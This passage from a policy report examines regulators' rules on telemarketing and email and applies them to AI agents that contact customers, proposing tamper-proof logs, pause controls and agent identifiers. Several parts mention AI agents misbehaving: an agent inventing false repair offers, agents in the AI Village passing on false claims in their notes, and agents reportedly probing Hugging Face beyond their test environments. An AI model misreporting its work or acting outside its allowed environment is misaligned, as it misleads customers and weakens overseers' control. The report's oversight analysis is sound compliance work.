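| Consent and opt-outs | No opt-out on the suppression list at 10:42:07 | Whether the firm could write to her |
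| Full text | The email as sent, including the subject line | What the firm promised |
| Checks run | Price check passed, AI reviewer raised no flag, no staff review | Which checks missed the promise |
| Reply | "When can you come and do the repair?" | When the firm first had a warning |

With such entries, staff can search for every email that the same model version wrote under version 7 of the instruction and contact everyone who received the false offer. If the entries left out the model version and the instruction, staff would have to search all the firm's email and guess when the problem began.

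The sending tool should write the log, and the AI agent should have no way to edit it. In the AI Village, agents passed on false claims in their own notes, so such notes make poor evidence. If staff ask an agent afterwards why it offered the repair, its answer is newly generated text and may not describe what happened. The log should also include messages the tool blocked. If the agent tries 200 times in a week to email people who have opted out, something is wrong even though no email went out.

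### Storage costs and privacy

Telemarketers told the FTC that keeping call records would be enormously expensive. The FTC had received a database of 56 million calls that took up 2.9 gigabytes, and it estimated that cloud storage cost about 20 cents per gigabyte a year. At the same size per call, the records of all 435 million calls that Dish produced for its trial would take up about 23 gigabytes and cost less than $5 a year to store.

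Storing full text and audio takes more space but costs little more. If each of the heating firm's emails takes up 20 kilobytes with its log entry, and each three-minute call takes up 0.7 megabytes, the firm adds roughly 8 gigabytes a month. Storing five years of these records would cost just under $100 a year. Setting up the system costs more. The FTC estimated that its new rules would require 50 hours of work per established company, or about $1,550 in wages, and a log for an AI agent would probably take longer.

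Privacy is a better reason to hesitate. The log would contain whatever customers tell the AI agent, including illnesses, debts and deaths in the family, and anyone who broke into it could read it all. Two privacy groups opposed the FTC's longer customer records unless it added protections. The FTC responded by forbidding anyone to sell, rent or use a list created to satisfy the record rules. The heating firm, for example, could not turn its compliance records into a list of sales prospects.

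Other privacy rules may require the firm to delete data. The Citizens Disability order required the companies to destroy most of their customer information within 30 days, but exempted records needed to show compliance with marketing laws. Canada's federal privacy law lets a business keep personal information only for as long as the purpose for collecting it requires. Some US states, including California, also generally require everyone on a confidential call to consent to recording.

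The firm can meet these duties together by storing different records separately and for different periods. It could keep records of sales calls for five years, which is also how long the FTC has to seek civil penalties, and delete the text of routine support emails much sooner unless there is a dispute. Only a few employees should be able to open full conversations. If a customer asks the firm to delete her data, it should still keep a record of her opt-out. Otherwise, if it later buys a list with her number on it, its AI agent may call her again.

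### What Ferguson said about audit trails

Zweifel-Keegan reports that FTC chair Ferguson also discussed logs as evidence in his September 2026 remarks on responsibility for AI agents, saying that "audit trails tell the real story".

In an opinion column for a privacy professionals' association, Zweifel-Keegan infers that the remark creates a de facto federal standard and that companies will need unalterable logs showing who authorised a task, what the AI agent could do and what limits applied. Ferguson announced no such requirement and, by Zweifel-Keegan's own account, rejects detailed European-style rules. An official's remark at a conference does not bind a court or the next FTC chair.

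The inference is more persuasive as practical advice. Dish lost the safe harbour before trial mainly because it could not document its procedures, and no FTC chair had to announce a new standard first. A company without logs may be unable to show that its AI agent had sound instructions, or that an outsider had hijacked it. But a good log can also prove the case against the company, for example by showing that a manager approved a misleading instruction.

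### When executives answer personally

Canada's anti-spam law lets the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC) penalise a company's officers and directors if they directed, authorised, assented to, acquiesced in or took part in a violation. The CRTC first used this power in April 2019, when it ordered Brian Conley, the former chief executive of nCrowd, to pay C$100,000 (CRTC, *Spamming Canadians results in $100,000 penalty for nCrowd’s Corporate Director*, 2019).

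nCrowd sold discount vouchers by email under several names. According to the CRTC (2019), people made 246 reports to Canada's spam reporting centre in about nine months. The commission found that the company had emailed people without their consent and without a working way to unsubscribe. It did not need to find that Conley had written or sent any of the emails. In a later notice, the CRTC explained that he "took no action and turned a blind eye" to how his companies acquired and used their mailing lists, although the lists were among their most valuable assets.

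nCrowd had already dissolved, as Cartt.ca (2019), a trade publication, reported, so a penalty against the company would probably have been worthless. The law allows a penalty against an officer even if the regulator takes no action against the company, a point that a lawyer stressed to Dobson, in *CEO faces $100,000 penalty under CASL*.

In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department also pursue individuals. Response Tree ran websites that collected people's details and supposed consent to sales calls. The company and its president, Derek Doherty, agreed to a court order (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Settles Suit Against Lead Generator*), accepting a $7 million penalty and a ban on collecting and selling leads (National Law Review's *FTC Reaches $7 Million Settlement Over Response Tree’s “Consent Farm” Sites*). In March 2026 a federal court in Missouri issued an injunction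 and a money judgment against Christopher Carroll in a case the FTC had referred to the Justice Department.

Courts can generally issue an injunction against an individual who took part in the unlawful conduct or had authority to control it. To make that individual pay for consumers' losses, they usually also require knowledge of the deception or reckless indifference to it. The orders against Dish, Career Education and Citizens Disability name only companies as defendants. Executives who closely manage small firms are probably at greater risk, because it is easier to show that they controlled the conduct.

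An AI agent's named owner should be someone who can change its instructions, read its logs and stop it. The Citizens Disability order offers a model, since it requires a named employee for the monitoring system. At the heating firm, the owner might be the service manager. Her name should be on every instruction she approves, and she should see the complaints and test results without having to ask for them.

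Naming an employee as the AI agent's owner does not shift the blame from the chief executive to her. If she reports that the agent keeps inventing offers and he tells her to leave it running until the end of the quarter, he has done more than Conley, who only failed to act. An owner without the power to stop the agent is only someone to blame, and a court has little reason to treat her appointment as real supervision.

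### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Governments have begun to write guidance specifically for AI agents. Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide for companies that deploy AI agents. The framework recommends measures but does not impose penalties.

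Singapore's framework for agentic AI has four parts, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026). Companies should assess risks and limit what an AI agent can do, make people accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users act responsibly through transparency and training.

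Most of this has a counterpart in the US orders. Dish had to limit what its retailers could do by letting them make sales calls only with written permission, and Citizens Disability has to make a particular employee accountable. But the orders are much more specific. A company told to ensure accountability "at critical points" can argue about which points are critical, whereas it is easy to check whether a company sent a warning within two days. The framework's advantage is that a company can follow it before anyone has been harmed, and can adapt it to AI agents that do much more than send messages.

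The advice about users is of limited help here. Training can help the heating firm's employees, and perhaps customers who chat with its AI agent, but it will not reach a stranger who gets an unwanted sales email and never chose to use the agent.

### Pausing an AI agent

Pausing an AI agent is like terminating a retailer, but a firm can do it much sooner. Dish's retailers were businesses with staff and customers, so it was fair to give them 30 days to correct a mistake before they lost their income. An AI agent has no income to lose, and in 30 days the heating firm's agent would send another 50,000 messages. Even in the two days Dish had to send a warning, the agent would send more than 3,000. A pause takes seconds, and the firm can reverse it if the alarm proves false.

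The pause has to work in the sending tool, because an AI agent may misread an instruction to stop, and messages it has already queued could still go out. The tool should refuse all messages of the paused kind, including those in the queue. It should also allow a partial pause, so that if the fault is in the renewal offers, the firm can stop those and keep sending appointment reminders. If the firm has to stop everything, incoming messages need to go to employees so that a customer who reports a gas leak still gets an answer.

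Any employee who handles complaints should be able to pause the AI agent without asking permission. A mistaken pause loses a few hours of sales, while waiting for a manager could let the agent send thousands of faulty messages. Software can also pause the agent automatically, for example when the agent tries to call someone on the suppression list for the second time in a day.

Restarting an agent should be harder than stopping it. Under the Citizens Disability order, a suspended lead generator must resubmit its material for review before the company can lift the suspension. Likewise, before an agent restarts, its owner should write down what went wrong, what has changed and which tests the agent has since passed. Whoever approves the restart should not earn a bonus on the agent's sales. Myerscough found that Dish had chosen its retailers only for their ability to bring in customers, and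 a sales manager near the end of a bad quarter would be tempted to judge an AI agent the same way.

The order's rule on repeated suspensions is also worth copying. If the heating firm has paused its renewal agent twice for inventing offers and the agent invents another, the firm should retire that combination of model and instructions instead of adding another sentence to the prompt. Renaming the agent would not count as replacing it. If a vendor runs the agent, the contract should let the firm stop it without a notice period.

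## What phone carriers, mail providers and AI companies must check

If the heating firm ignores complaints and leaves a faulty AI agent running, other companies may still be able to stop its messages. A phone company connects the calls, mail providers deliver the emails, and an AI company supplies the model that writes both. In the United States, phone companies have detailed duties to keep illegal calls off their networks. AI companies' duties are much less clear.

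### Helping someone break the sales call rules

Under the TSR, a supplier that substantially assists a violator is liable if it knows of the violations or consciously avoids knowing, but not if it is merely careless. According to the FTC's guide to the rule, supplying mailing lists, dialling software or phone service can be substantial assistance, and so can helping to write a sales script or collect payments. Cleaning the telemarketer's office or delivering lunch there is not, because it has little to do with the violations. An AI calling service may dial the number, connect the call and write what the caller says, so it would struggle to argue that its help was incidental, and a case against it would probably depend on what it knew.

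VoIP Terminator sold internet phone service (VoIP). In April 2022 the company, an affiliate and their officer Muhammed Usman Khan agreed to settle charges that they had assisted illegal telemarketing. They neither admitted nor denied the charges. Their customers had allegedly played recorded sales messages, called people on the do-not-call registry and displayed false caller ID numbers.

The order attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Consent Motion for Entry of Consent Decree* (2022) requires VoIP Terminator to screen every customer before providing service and again each year. The company must find out what the customer sells, who owns it, which employee is responsible for obeying the telemarketing rules, and whether anyone has sued it over illegal calls. A telemarketer must also prove that it may use each number it displays. VoIP Terminator has to check the answers,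 for example by looking at the customer's websites and listening to recorded messages that others have complained about.

The carrier must drop a customer immediately if, within 60 days, it receives three complaints from other carriers or requests to trace the customer's calls, even if nobody has shown that any of the calls was illegal. Because the limit is a fixed number rather than a percentage of calls, it is strict for a customer that makes millions of calls and lenient for one that spreads its calls over several accounts.

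The order also forbids the defendants to assist callers they "should know" are breaking the law, so carelessness no longer excuses them. It suspended the entire $3,256,190 penalty based on their sworn financial statements. If those statements were true, the screening duties are therefore the main consequence.

### How a phone company signs a call

Caller ID is easy to fake because the caller's own equipment can supply the number. Since 2021 the FCC has required large phone companies, and later most others, to sign calls on their internet-based networks under a set of technical standards called STIR/SHAKEN. It works as follows:

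1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
2. It grades the call. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use this number. A B means that it knows only the customer. A C means that it knows neither, usually because the call arrived from another network, often abroad.
3. It puts the grade, both phone numbers and the time into a short record, signs the record with a secret digital key and sends it along with the call.
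4. The recipient's phone company uses a public certificate to check who signed the record and that nobody has altered it. It can then show the recipient a "verified" label, or use the result to help decide whether to block the call.

A valid signature with an A grade proves that a particular phone company vouched for the caller's right to use the number, but not that the recipient consented to the call or that the caller is telling the truth. If the heating firm's AI agent phones someone on the suppression list from the firm's own number, the call still qualifies for an A grade.

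Signatures can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment. Marashlian (2026), in *FCC targets robocall bad actor providers with new know your upstream provider*, describes a draft proposal that the FCC scheduled for its 20 May meeting. The proposal would tighten the grading, close gaps that let calls through without reliable signatures, and give phone companies more specific duties to know the providers that pass calls to them.

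### Tracing a call back to its source

Traceback finds the source of a call even if nobody signed it. The FCC-designated Industry Traceback Group, run by the trade association USTelecom, starts with one suspicious call and asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the company whose customer placed the call.

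Tracing a robocall to its source works only if every company that carried the call answers traceback requests. US rules give them 24 hours to respond. In November 2026 the FCC cut off eight providers that had failed to answer several requests, and gave all other providers two days to stop accepting their calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

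Phone companies must file a statement in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database about whether they sign their calls and what they do to prevent illegal ones. Other phone companies must not accept calls directly from a provider that is missing from the database, so the FCC can end a company's business by removing it. But companies write the statements themselves, and a bad provider can claim to have excellent procedures. Forty-nine attorneys general sent the FCC suggestions for strengthening the database, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

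If an AI calling service uses one phone account for 300 client firms, a traceback ends at the service, and only its records show whose AI agent made the call. The service should therefore give each client its own numbers, or at least log which client placed each call.

### The fake Biden calls

The AI-voiced calls that imitated President Biden went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary. The state's attorney general estimated that there were 5,000 to 25,000 calls. They displayed the phone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was not involved.

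Investigators traced the calls to Lingo Telecom and then to its customer, a Texas company called Life Corporation. The public learned who had commissioned them in February, when a New Orleans magician told NBC News that the political consultant Steve Kramer had paid him to make the recording. Kramer admitted it and said he had wanted to warn people about AI.

Lingo signed calls with an A grade, although the caller had no right to use Sullivan's number. The FCC's *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a draft proposal from April, cites the agency's finding that Lingo failed to use reasonable procedures to know its customers. In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, to collect proof of each customer's name, address and place of registration, and to verify the customer's line of business, for example from a website or shop front.

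The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a false phone number. Based on the attorney general's estimate of the number of calls, that is $240 to $1,200 per call. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate.

The signature was wrong about the number, but it identified Lingo as the company that had vouched for it, which made Lingo easier to hold responsible. Neither the signing process nor the $6 million fine required anyone to check whose voice was on the recording.

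### How mail providers authenticate email

The "From" line of an email is as easy to fake as caller ID. Mail providers use three checks, all based on records that the owner of a domain, such as the heating firm's web address, publishes online.

| Check | What the recipient's mail provider examines | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Whether the sending server is on the domain owner's published list | The domain in the hidden return address permits this server |
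| DKIM | Whether the email's digital signature fits the domain's public key | The signing domain took responsibility for the email, and nobody has since changed the signed parts |
| DMARC | Whether the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The email came through a sender that the visible domain authorised |

With DMARC, the domain owner also publishes a request for mail providers to deliver, send to spam or reject emails that fail the check. Google requires bulk senders to set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC.

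The checks stop a stranger from using the heating firm's exact domain, but the stranger can still register a similar domain and set up all three checks correctly for it. The checks also don't catch the firm's own mistakes. If its AI agent promises a customer a free boiler repair by mistake, the email passes every check because it came from the firm.

If the firm denied making the promise, the DKIM signature would give the customer good evidence that the email had left the firm's system with that wording, provided she kept the original email and someone could still obtain the key. The signature would not show whether a person or an AI agent wrote the email.

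### The FCC's 2026 steps on customers and phone numbers

A phone company must already take "affirmative, effective measures" to keep new and renewing customers from making illegal calls, including knowing who those customers are. The rule lets the company choose the measures. On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to seek comment on more specific duties, according to *FCC Proposes Stronger “Know Your Customer” Rules* (2026).

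The FCC modeled its April draft on the requirement that banks verify who opens an account. A phone company might have to collect each customer's name, physical address, government identification number and a second phone number. For customers that make many calls, it would also record the purpose of the calls and the internet address they come from. It might have to keep these records for four years after the customer leaves so that investigators could still use them.

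The FCC also proposed to set penalties per call, so a phone company that failed to check one customer could owe a separate penalty for each illegal call that customer made. This would give companies a strong reason to examine their largest customers first. It could also lead them to refuse small or foreign businesses that are honest but expensive to verify.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes to Clarify and Expand Know-Your-Customer Obligations for Voice Providers* (2026) adds that the FCC asked about a safe harbour for phone companies that use effective AI or other automated systems to check customers and prevent illegal calls. The value of the safe harbour would depend largely on how the agency measured "effective". If it looked only at whether a company had bought such a system, a company could qualify with one that didn't work. The FCC does not appear to have turned these proposals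 into final rules so far.

The FCC has also tightened its rules on access to phone numbers. Some VoIP providers can get numbers directly from the national pool instead of through another phone company. In December 2025 the FCC put all of these providers under the same consumer protection rules. On 19 November 2026 it voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). New and existing VoIP providers with direct access will also need new certifications focused on national security (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*).

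The FCC said the order would keep numbers from "bad actors" behind illegal robocall campaigns. China's commerce ministry called the order malicious and without factual basis, according to The Straits Times' *China slams ‘malicious’ US ban on telecom firms’ phone number access* (2026). The plan before the vote also gave fears of spying as a reason.

A ban on direct access to phone numbers may do little against callers who get their numbers from a reseller. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Weighs Efforts to Address Robocalls as Industry Pushes Back* (2026) reports that scam calls persist, particularly when they come from overseas or pass through complex networks of resold numbers. For these calls, checking each customer probably matters more than restricting who can get numbers directly from the national pool.

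### Whether these duties reach AI companies

The FCC's know-your-customer rules apply to companies that provide phone service, which may include an AI calling service that also supplies the phone line. The rules don't apply to a company that only supplies a language model, so a claim against it would have to rest on more general rules.

Under the Telemarketing Sales Rule (TSR), it is hard to show that a model's supplier knew about a violation. The FTC lists help with scripts as a form of substantial assistance, and a model that writes a sales pitch provides that help. But the supplier usually cannot tell from the text whether the person being contacted is on the do-not-call registry.

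CAN-SPAM exempts "routine conveyance", which means automatically transmitting or handling an email whose recipients someone else has chosen. An ordinary mail provider clearly fits. A company that runs an AI agent on its own servers fits less well if a user says "find 500 people who might like my project" and the agent chooses them. The company could argue that the user chose the recipients by using its tool. That argument gets weaker as the agent does more between receiving the instruction and sending the emails, though no court appears to have decided the point.

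The FCC said in 2015 that a calling platform can count as the caller under the TCPA if it is heavily enough involved in placing the call. One factor is whether the platform knowingly let a customer use it unlawfully. Courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretation, but they may still find it persuasive.

William Lowry, a consumer in Virginia, is trying to take this much further in Lowry v. OpenAI. National Law Review's *OPENAI LIABLE FOR ROBOCALLS/TEXTS* (2025), a post by the law firm Troutman Amin, describes the complaint. Lowry wants to hold OpenAI directly liable for marketing texts from the company Fresh Start Group, which used numbers obtained from Twilio, a communications company he also sued. He seeks to represent everyone in the United States who received marketing messages generated on an OpenAI platform even though their number was on the do-not-call list and OpenAI did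 not have consent to message them.

Troutman Amin estimates that OpenAI's theoretical exposure could exceed a trillion dollars. The firm bases this on its anecdotal impression that callers use OpenAI's models for hundreds of millions of calls and texts a day, at least 1% of them illegal. At $500 each, 2 million illegal messages a day would come to $1 billion a day, or about $1.5 trillion over the four years for which people can sue. The firm expects massive hurdles and thinks a court would never accept such a broad class.

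The suit has other weaknesses. On the facts described, OpenAI generated the texts and Fresh Start sent them. The claim against Twilio looks somewhat stronger, because running the system that sends an unlawful text is much closer to placing a call than writing the text is. A court that agreed with the July 2026 ruling in Steidinger would also reject any do-not-call claim over texts. No decision in the suit appears to have been reported.

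### Rytr and the FTC's investigation

The FTC's action against Rytr tested whether an AI company is responsible for deception that its tool makes easy. Rytr's writing service could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information, and the FTC alleged in 2024 that the reviews would probably be false. The order barred Rytr from selling a service dedicated to generating reviews.

In a dissent joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Ferguson argued that the FTC had to prove substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. By Zweifel-Keegan's summary, Ferguson believed that punishing a developer because others could misuse a general tool stretches the agency's authority and discourages innovation. The FTC withdrew the order under Ferguson's leadership, finding that the original case had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

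Ferguson's objection is strong when the only evidence is that a product could be misused, since even a word processor can produce fake reviews. The objection is weaker when a supplier has specific warnings. If 50 people told an AI company that one account was sending them false invoices, and the company kept serving that account, the case would look more like VoIP Terminator than Rytr. The withdrawal of the Rytr order would not protect that company, because the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of unlawful use.

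The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which AI agents acted outside their test environments, for example by probing the AI platform Hugging Face for security flaws. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed sending subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

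The investigation's reported subjects do not include unwanted calls or emails. It also concerns what the companies' own AI agents did, so it could end in penalties without settling whether a model supplier is responsible for a customer's messages. Still, it suggests that Ferguson's leniency towards toolmakers has limits.

### What an AI company can see

The best reason to give AI companies some responsibility is that they can see patterns across customers. Suppose 300 firms use the same AI calling service, and a model update makes it misunderstand people who say "I'd rather you didn't ring me". If each firm gets one complaint in a month, each may reasonably think it a one-off. The company running the service could see all 300 complaints and fix their shared cause. It could also recognise a caller that opens a new account each time the old one closes, which no single recipient or client firm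 can do.

A supplier of general models has much less useful information. Its customers use the same model for sales emails, school essays and love letters. Whether a sales call is lawful often depends on a consent record in the customer's database, which the supplier never sees. The supplier might receive the text of a renewal offer but be unable to tell that the price is wrong. If it were liable for such messages anyway, it would probably refuse many harmless requests or pass the cost on to honest customers.

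Privacy is another objection. To look for violations, a supplier would have to examine its customers' correspondence, including messages about medical appointments, debts and legal disputes. Automated scanning means fewer people read it, but someone still has to look at what the software flags. Some business customers choose a supplier because it promises not to keep their data.

Companies can collect much of the useful evidence without reading messages. VoIP Terminator's duties depend mostly on who the customer is, what it says its business is, and how many complaints and traceback requests it attracts. Mail providers can count spam reports and failed deliveries without deciding whether an email is true. An AI calling service could likewise count opt-outs and hang-ups.

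The duty should therefore depend on what the company does. A service that places calls or sends emails for customers should verify their identities, monitor complaints and cut off customers who keep breaking the rules. A company that only supplies the model should investigate specific warnings and stop serving any customer it finds using the model unlawfully, but it should not have to screen every sentence for marketing violations. If it also runs the AI agent and the sending tool, it should have the same duties as the calling or email service.

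### Identifiers for AI agents

The checks on calls and emails don't show whether an AI agent sent a message, or which agent did. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. People dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where AI systems could have a large effect on the world, such as by contacting real people.

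*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the login standards that already let people give one app limited access to another. An AI agent would carry a digital credential showing who had authorised it and what it was allowed to do. A sending tool could then reject an email to a stranger if the credential covered only existing customers.

A simple version for email would put the identifier in the hidden header and include it in the DKIM signature. If the heating firm's renewal agent drew complaints, Gmail could slow that agent's emails and keep delivering appointment reminders from the firm's other agents. With such an identifier, Bruce Schneier could have looked up who was running the self-described autonomous AI agent that emailed him.

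Like STIR/SHAKEN, an identifier would not prove that a message is true. It would also depend on honest registration, and Lingo's A grade shows how easily a trusted company can vouch for something false. A spammer could also leave the identifier out and pretend to be a person. Mail providers could refuse unlabelled email from AI agents only if they could tell, without the identifier, that an agent had sent it.

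Identifiers would work better where senders depend on a company that can require them. A phone company could require an AI calling service to register each client's AI agent before assigning a number, and an email service could require the same before accepting bulk mail. The case is weaker for a private person whose AI agent writes a few emails a week. A permanent identifier would let recipients link all her messages, so she should at least get a code that only her mail provider can connect to her name.

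## Whether enforcement reduced unwanted calls and email

US regulators have pursued telemarketers and spammers for more than twenty years. Success could mean that people receive fewer unwanted messages, that the firms regulators can identify behave better, or that violators actually pay penalties and compensation. One of these can happen without the others. For example, Dish paid $210 million, but that does not show that people received fewer unwanted calls.

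### Complaints and call volume

The FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) counts the complaints people file about unwanted calls in each fiscal year, which ends in September.

| Fiscal year | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million |
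| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million |

Robocall complaints rose by 46% in 2025. They are still well below their 2017 peak, according to Orrick's *FTC reports to Congress on National Do Not Call Registry* (2026).

In the FTC's 2025 figures, complaints about unwanted calls were about 48% lower than in 2021, which the agency announced as a drop in "unwanted calls" themselves. The FTC does not verify complaints, and they come from people who chose to report a call, not from a survey. Complaints can fall even if people get just as many calls, because some people stop answering unknown numbers or decide that reporting them is pointless.

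The timing is also weak evidence that enforcement reduced complaints. The FTC's release on the 2024 figures mentioned the falling complaints alongside its 2023 crackdown, the largest on illegal telemarketing in its history. But the crackdown came only in July 2023, and complaints had already dropped by 39% in fiscal 2022 and 31% in fiscal 2023. They fell by 1.6% the following year and then rose.

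Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that annual robocalls, as estimated by the call-blocking company YouMail, have stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years. The estimate was 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. YouMail counts calls to its own users and scales the result up to the whole country (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026), but people who install a blocking app may get more unwanted calls than average. The total also includes calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. In July 2026, when the monthly estimate reached a one-year high of 4.35 billion, sales and suspected scam calls made up 49% of it (ConsumerAffairs, 2026).

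The trend may be worse if only unwanted calls are counted. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites a consumer group's average of 2.56 billion a month for 2025, the highest since 2019. That figure apparently covers only scam and sales calls, since YouMail's total is about 4.4 billion a month. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reports that attorneys general who want stricter FCC rules cite 29.6 billion scam calls and texts in 2025. In October WJR, the radio station that published *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026), reported that unwanted calls were declining, which is hard to reconcile with that headline.

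The apparent effect of enforcement depends heavily on the starting date of the comparison. Fortune (2021) reported that robocalls fell below 3 billion in April 2020 because of the pandemic, then reached 4.6 billion in February 2021 during a wave of car warranty scams. Almost any policy looks like a failure if the comparison starts in spring 2020, and many look like a success if it starts a year later.

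### What unused phone numbers recorded

Researchers can avoid some of these problems with a honeypot, a set of phone numbers that nobody uses. Apart from misdialled calls and calls for a number's previous owner, everything that arrives is unsolicited. Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024), in *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, analysed about 10 million calls to one honeypot from April 2019 to May 2024. They found a slow decline, which they estimated at between 25% and 50%, and could not attribute it to any single cause. Monthly call numbers varied so much that a linear downward trend explains only 23% of the variation. An earlier study from the same university, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Who's Calling?*, had found a steady rate over 11 months, so a year of data can miss a trend this slow.

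The five-year study also tested one enforcement programme, the FTC's Project Point of No Entry. The FTC took action against 31 companies that let foreign calls into the US phone network, using 1,353 traced calls as evidence. The researchers matched recordings of those calls to the robocalls in their honeypot. About 5.5% of the robocalls belonged to campaigns the FTC had targeted, which is a large share for 31 actions. About 99% of those campaigns stopped.

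The campaigns stopped late, however. The honeypot had picked them up an average of 387 days before they first appeared in the FTC's evidence. The heating firm's AI agent would send about 640,000 messages in that time. One surviving scam, which threatened to cut off people's electricity within 30 minutes, had spread its calls over ten phone companies, so losing one company did not stop it.

The 99% figure probably overstates what the FTC achieved. The researchers had no comparison group of similar campaigns that the FTC left alone, and robocall campaigns often end on their own. More than half of the callback numbers in the honeypot's recordings were in use for less than a day. The researchers also defined a campaign as a set of calls with nearly identical audio, so a scammer who recorded a new message would count as having stopped. This method would not detect a campaign by an AI agent that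 words every call differently.

Altwlkany and colleagues, of the communications company Infobip, ran a honeypot with about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 numbers in other countries between June 2025 and February 2026, with some breaks. Each US number received 692.6 calls on average, and each foreign number 4.25. The United States has some of the best-known penalties for robocalls, yet its numbers received about 160 times as many calls. Heavy penalties on paper are therefore not enough. They may still help, because the United States is also a rich market where calls are cheap, and Congress passed its laws in response to the problem.

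### Robocalls with valid signatures

Robocallers have adapted to the call-signing rules of 2021. In the honeypot that Prasad and colleagues studied, about 60% of unsolicited calls were signed in November 2021 and about 80% in May 2024. About half of the 2024 calls had the highest signature grade, A.

Many ordinary calls still arrive without a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that a record 54.8% of the calls its customers received were signed, up from 38.2% in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025* (2025). TransNexus sells signing software, and its customers may not be typical. Another vendor, TNS (2026), found that 85% of calls between the largest carriers were signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of calls between smaller ones, which are slower to replace old equipment.

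The grades help somewhat in identifying robocalls. According to TransNexus, 1.6% of A-graded calls in August 2026 were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of C-graded calls. But a phone company that blocked every C-graded call would block about twelve other calls for each robocall. An A is also easy to get from some providers. The ten providers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed.

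Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that signing has not been effective. It has not stopped robocalls. It is harder to tell whether it had any effect, because unsolicited calls to one honeypot declined as signing spread, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. In its May 2026 proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor*, the FCC blames uneven implementation, arguing that its measures are only as effective as the phone companies that carry them out.

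### Email laws compared with email filters

For email, the clearest sign of better conduct comes from well-known companies. In 2005, soon after CAN-SPAM took effect, FTC staff signed up for email from leading online retailers and then opted out, and 89% of the retailers honoured the requests. But in a 2009 study, the criminologist Alex Kigerl compared spam from before and after the law and found no observable effect on the total amount. The law took effect across the United States on the same day, so he had no unaffected group for comparison, but a large drop would probably have shown up anyway.

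The security company Cloudmark found that spam sent from Canada fell by 37% after CASL took effect in 2014, and that Canadians received 29% less email of all kinds. Cloudmark sold spam filters, and its simple before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, the declines are consistent with Canadian businesses cleaning up their mailing lists for fear of the law. Some of the lost email was probably newsletters that people had wanted. Foreign spammers had little reason to change what they did.

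The evidence for filters is much better, because researchers can filter some addresses and not others. In another 2005 experiment, FTC staff posted new email addresses online, 50 at a provider without a filter and 50 at each of two providers with one. In five weeks the unfiltered addresses received 8,885 spam messages, while the filtered groups received 1,208 and 422, or 86% and 95% fewer. No study of CAN-SPAM or CASL has found a reduction close to that size.

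Cutting off a spammer's suppliers can work too, at least for a while. In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in California whose servers controlled large networks of hacked computers. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost overnight. Within about five months it had returned to its old level, because the spammers had found other hosts.

Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, or 265 billion fewer, after its rules for bulk senders took effect that February. It also found that 50% more bulk senders were following its security advice. These are the company's own figures, and they measure authentication, not whether anyone wanted the email. A spammer can authenticate a domain, just as a robocaller can get A-level attestation for its calls, so the effect on spam was probably much smaller than 65%.

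### Fines imposed and fines paid

Between 2015 and early 2019, the FCC ordered robocallers and others who violated telemarketing rules to pay $208.4 million. It had collected $6,790 of that, or about three cents for every $1,000, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Fox News republished.

The FCC cannot collect its own fines. It first proposes a penalty, which the accused can contest, and then issues an order. If the accused does not pay, the FCC must refer the case to the Justice Department, which has to sue in federal court, where the accused can dispute the facts again. The department can also settle or drop the case. An FCC spokesman quoted by Boing Boing (2019) said that many violators are individuals and small operations that cannot pay in full. Kelley Drye's *Battle Over Collection of Robocall Fines Illustrates Broader Enforcement Issues* also argues that the agency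 did not lack willpower.

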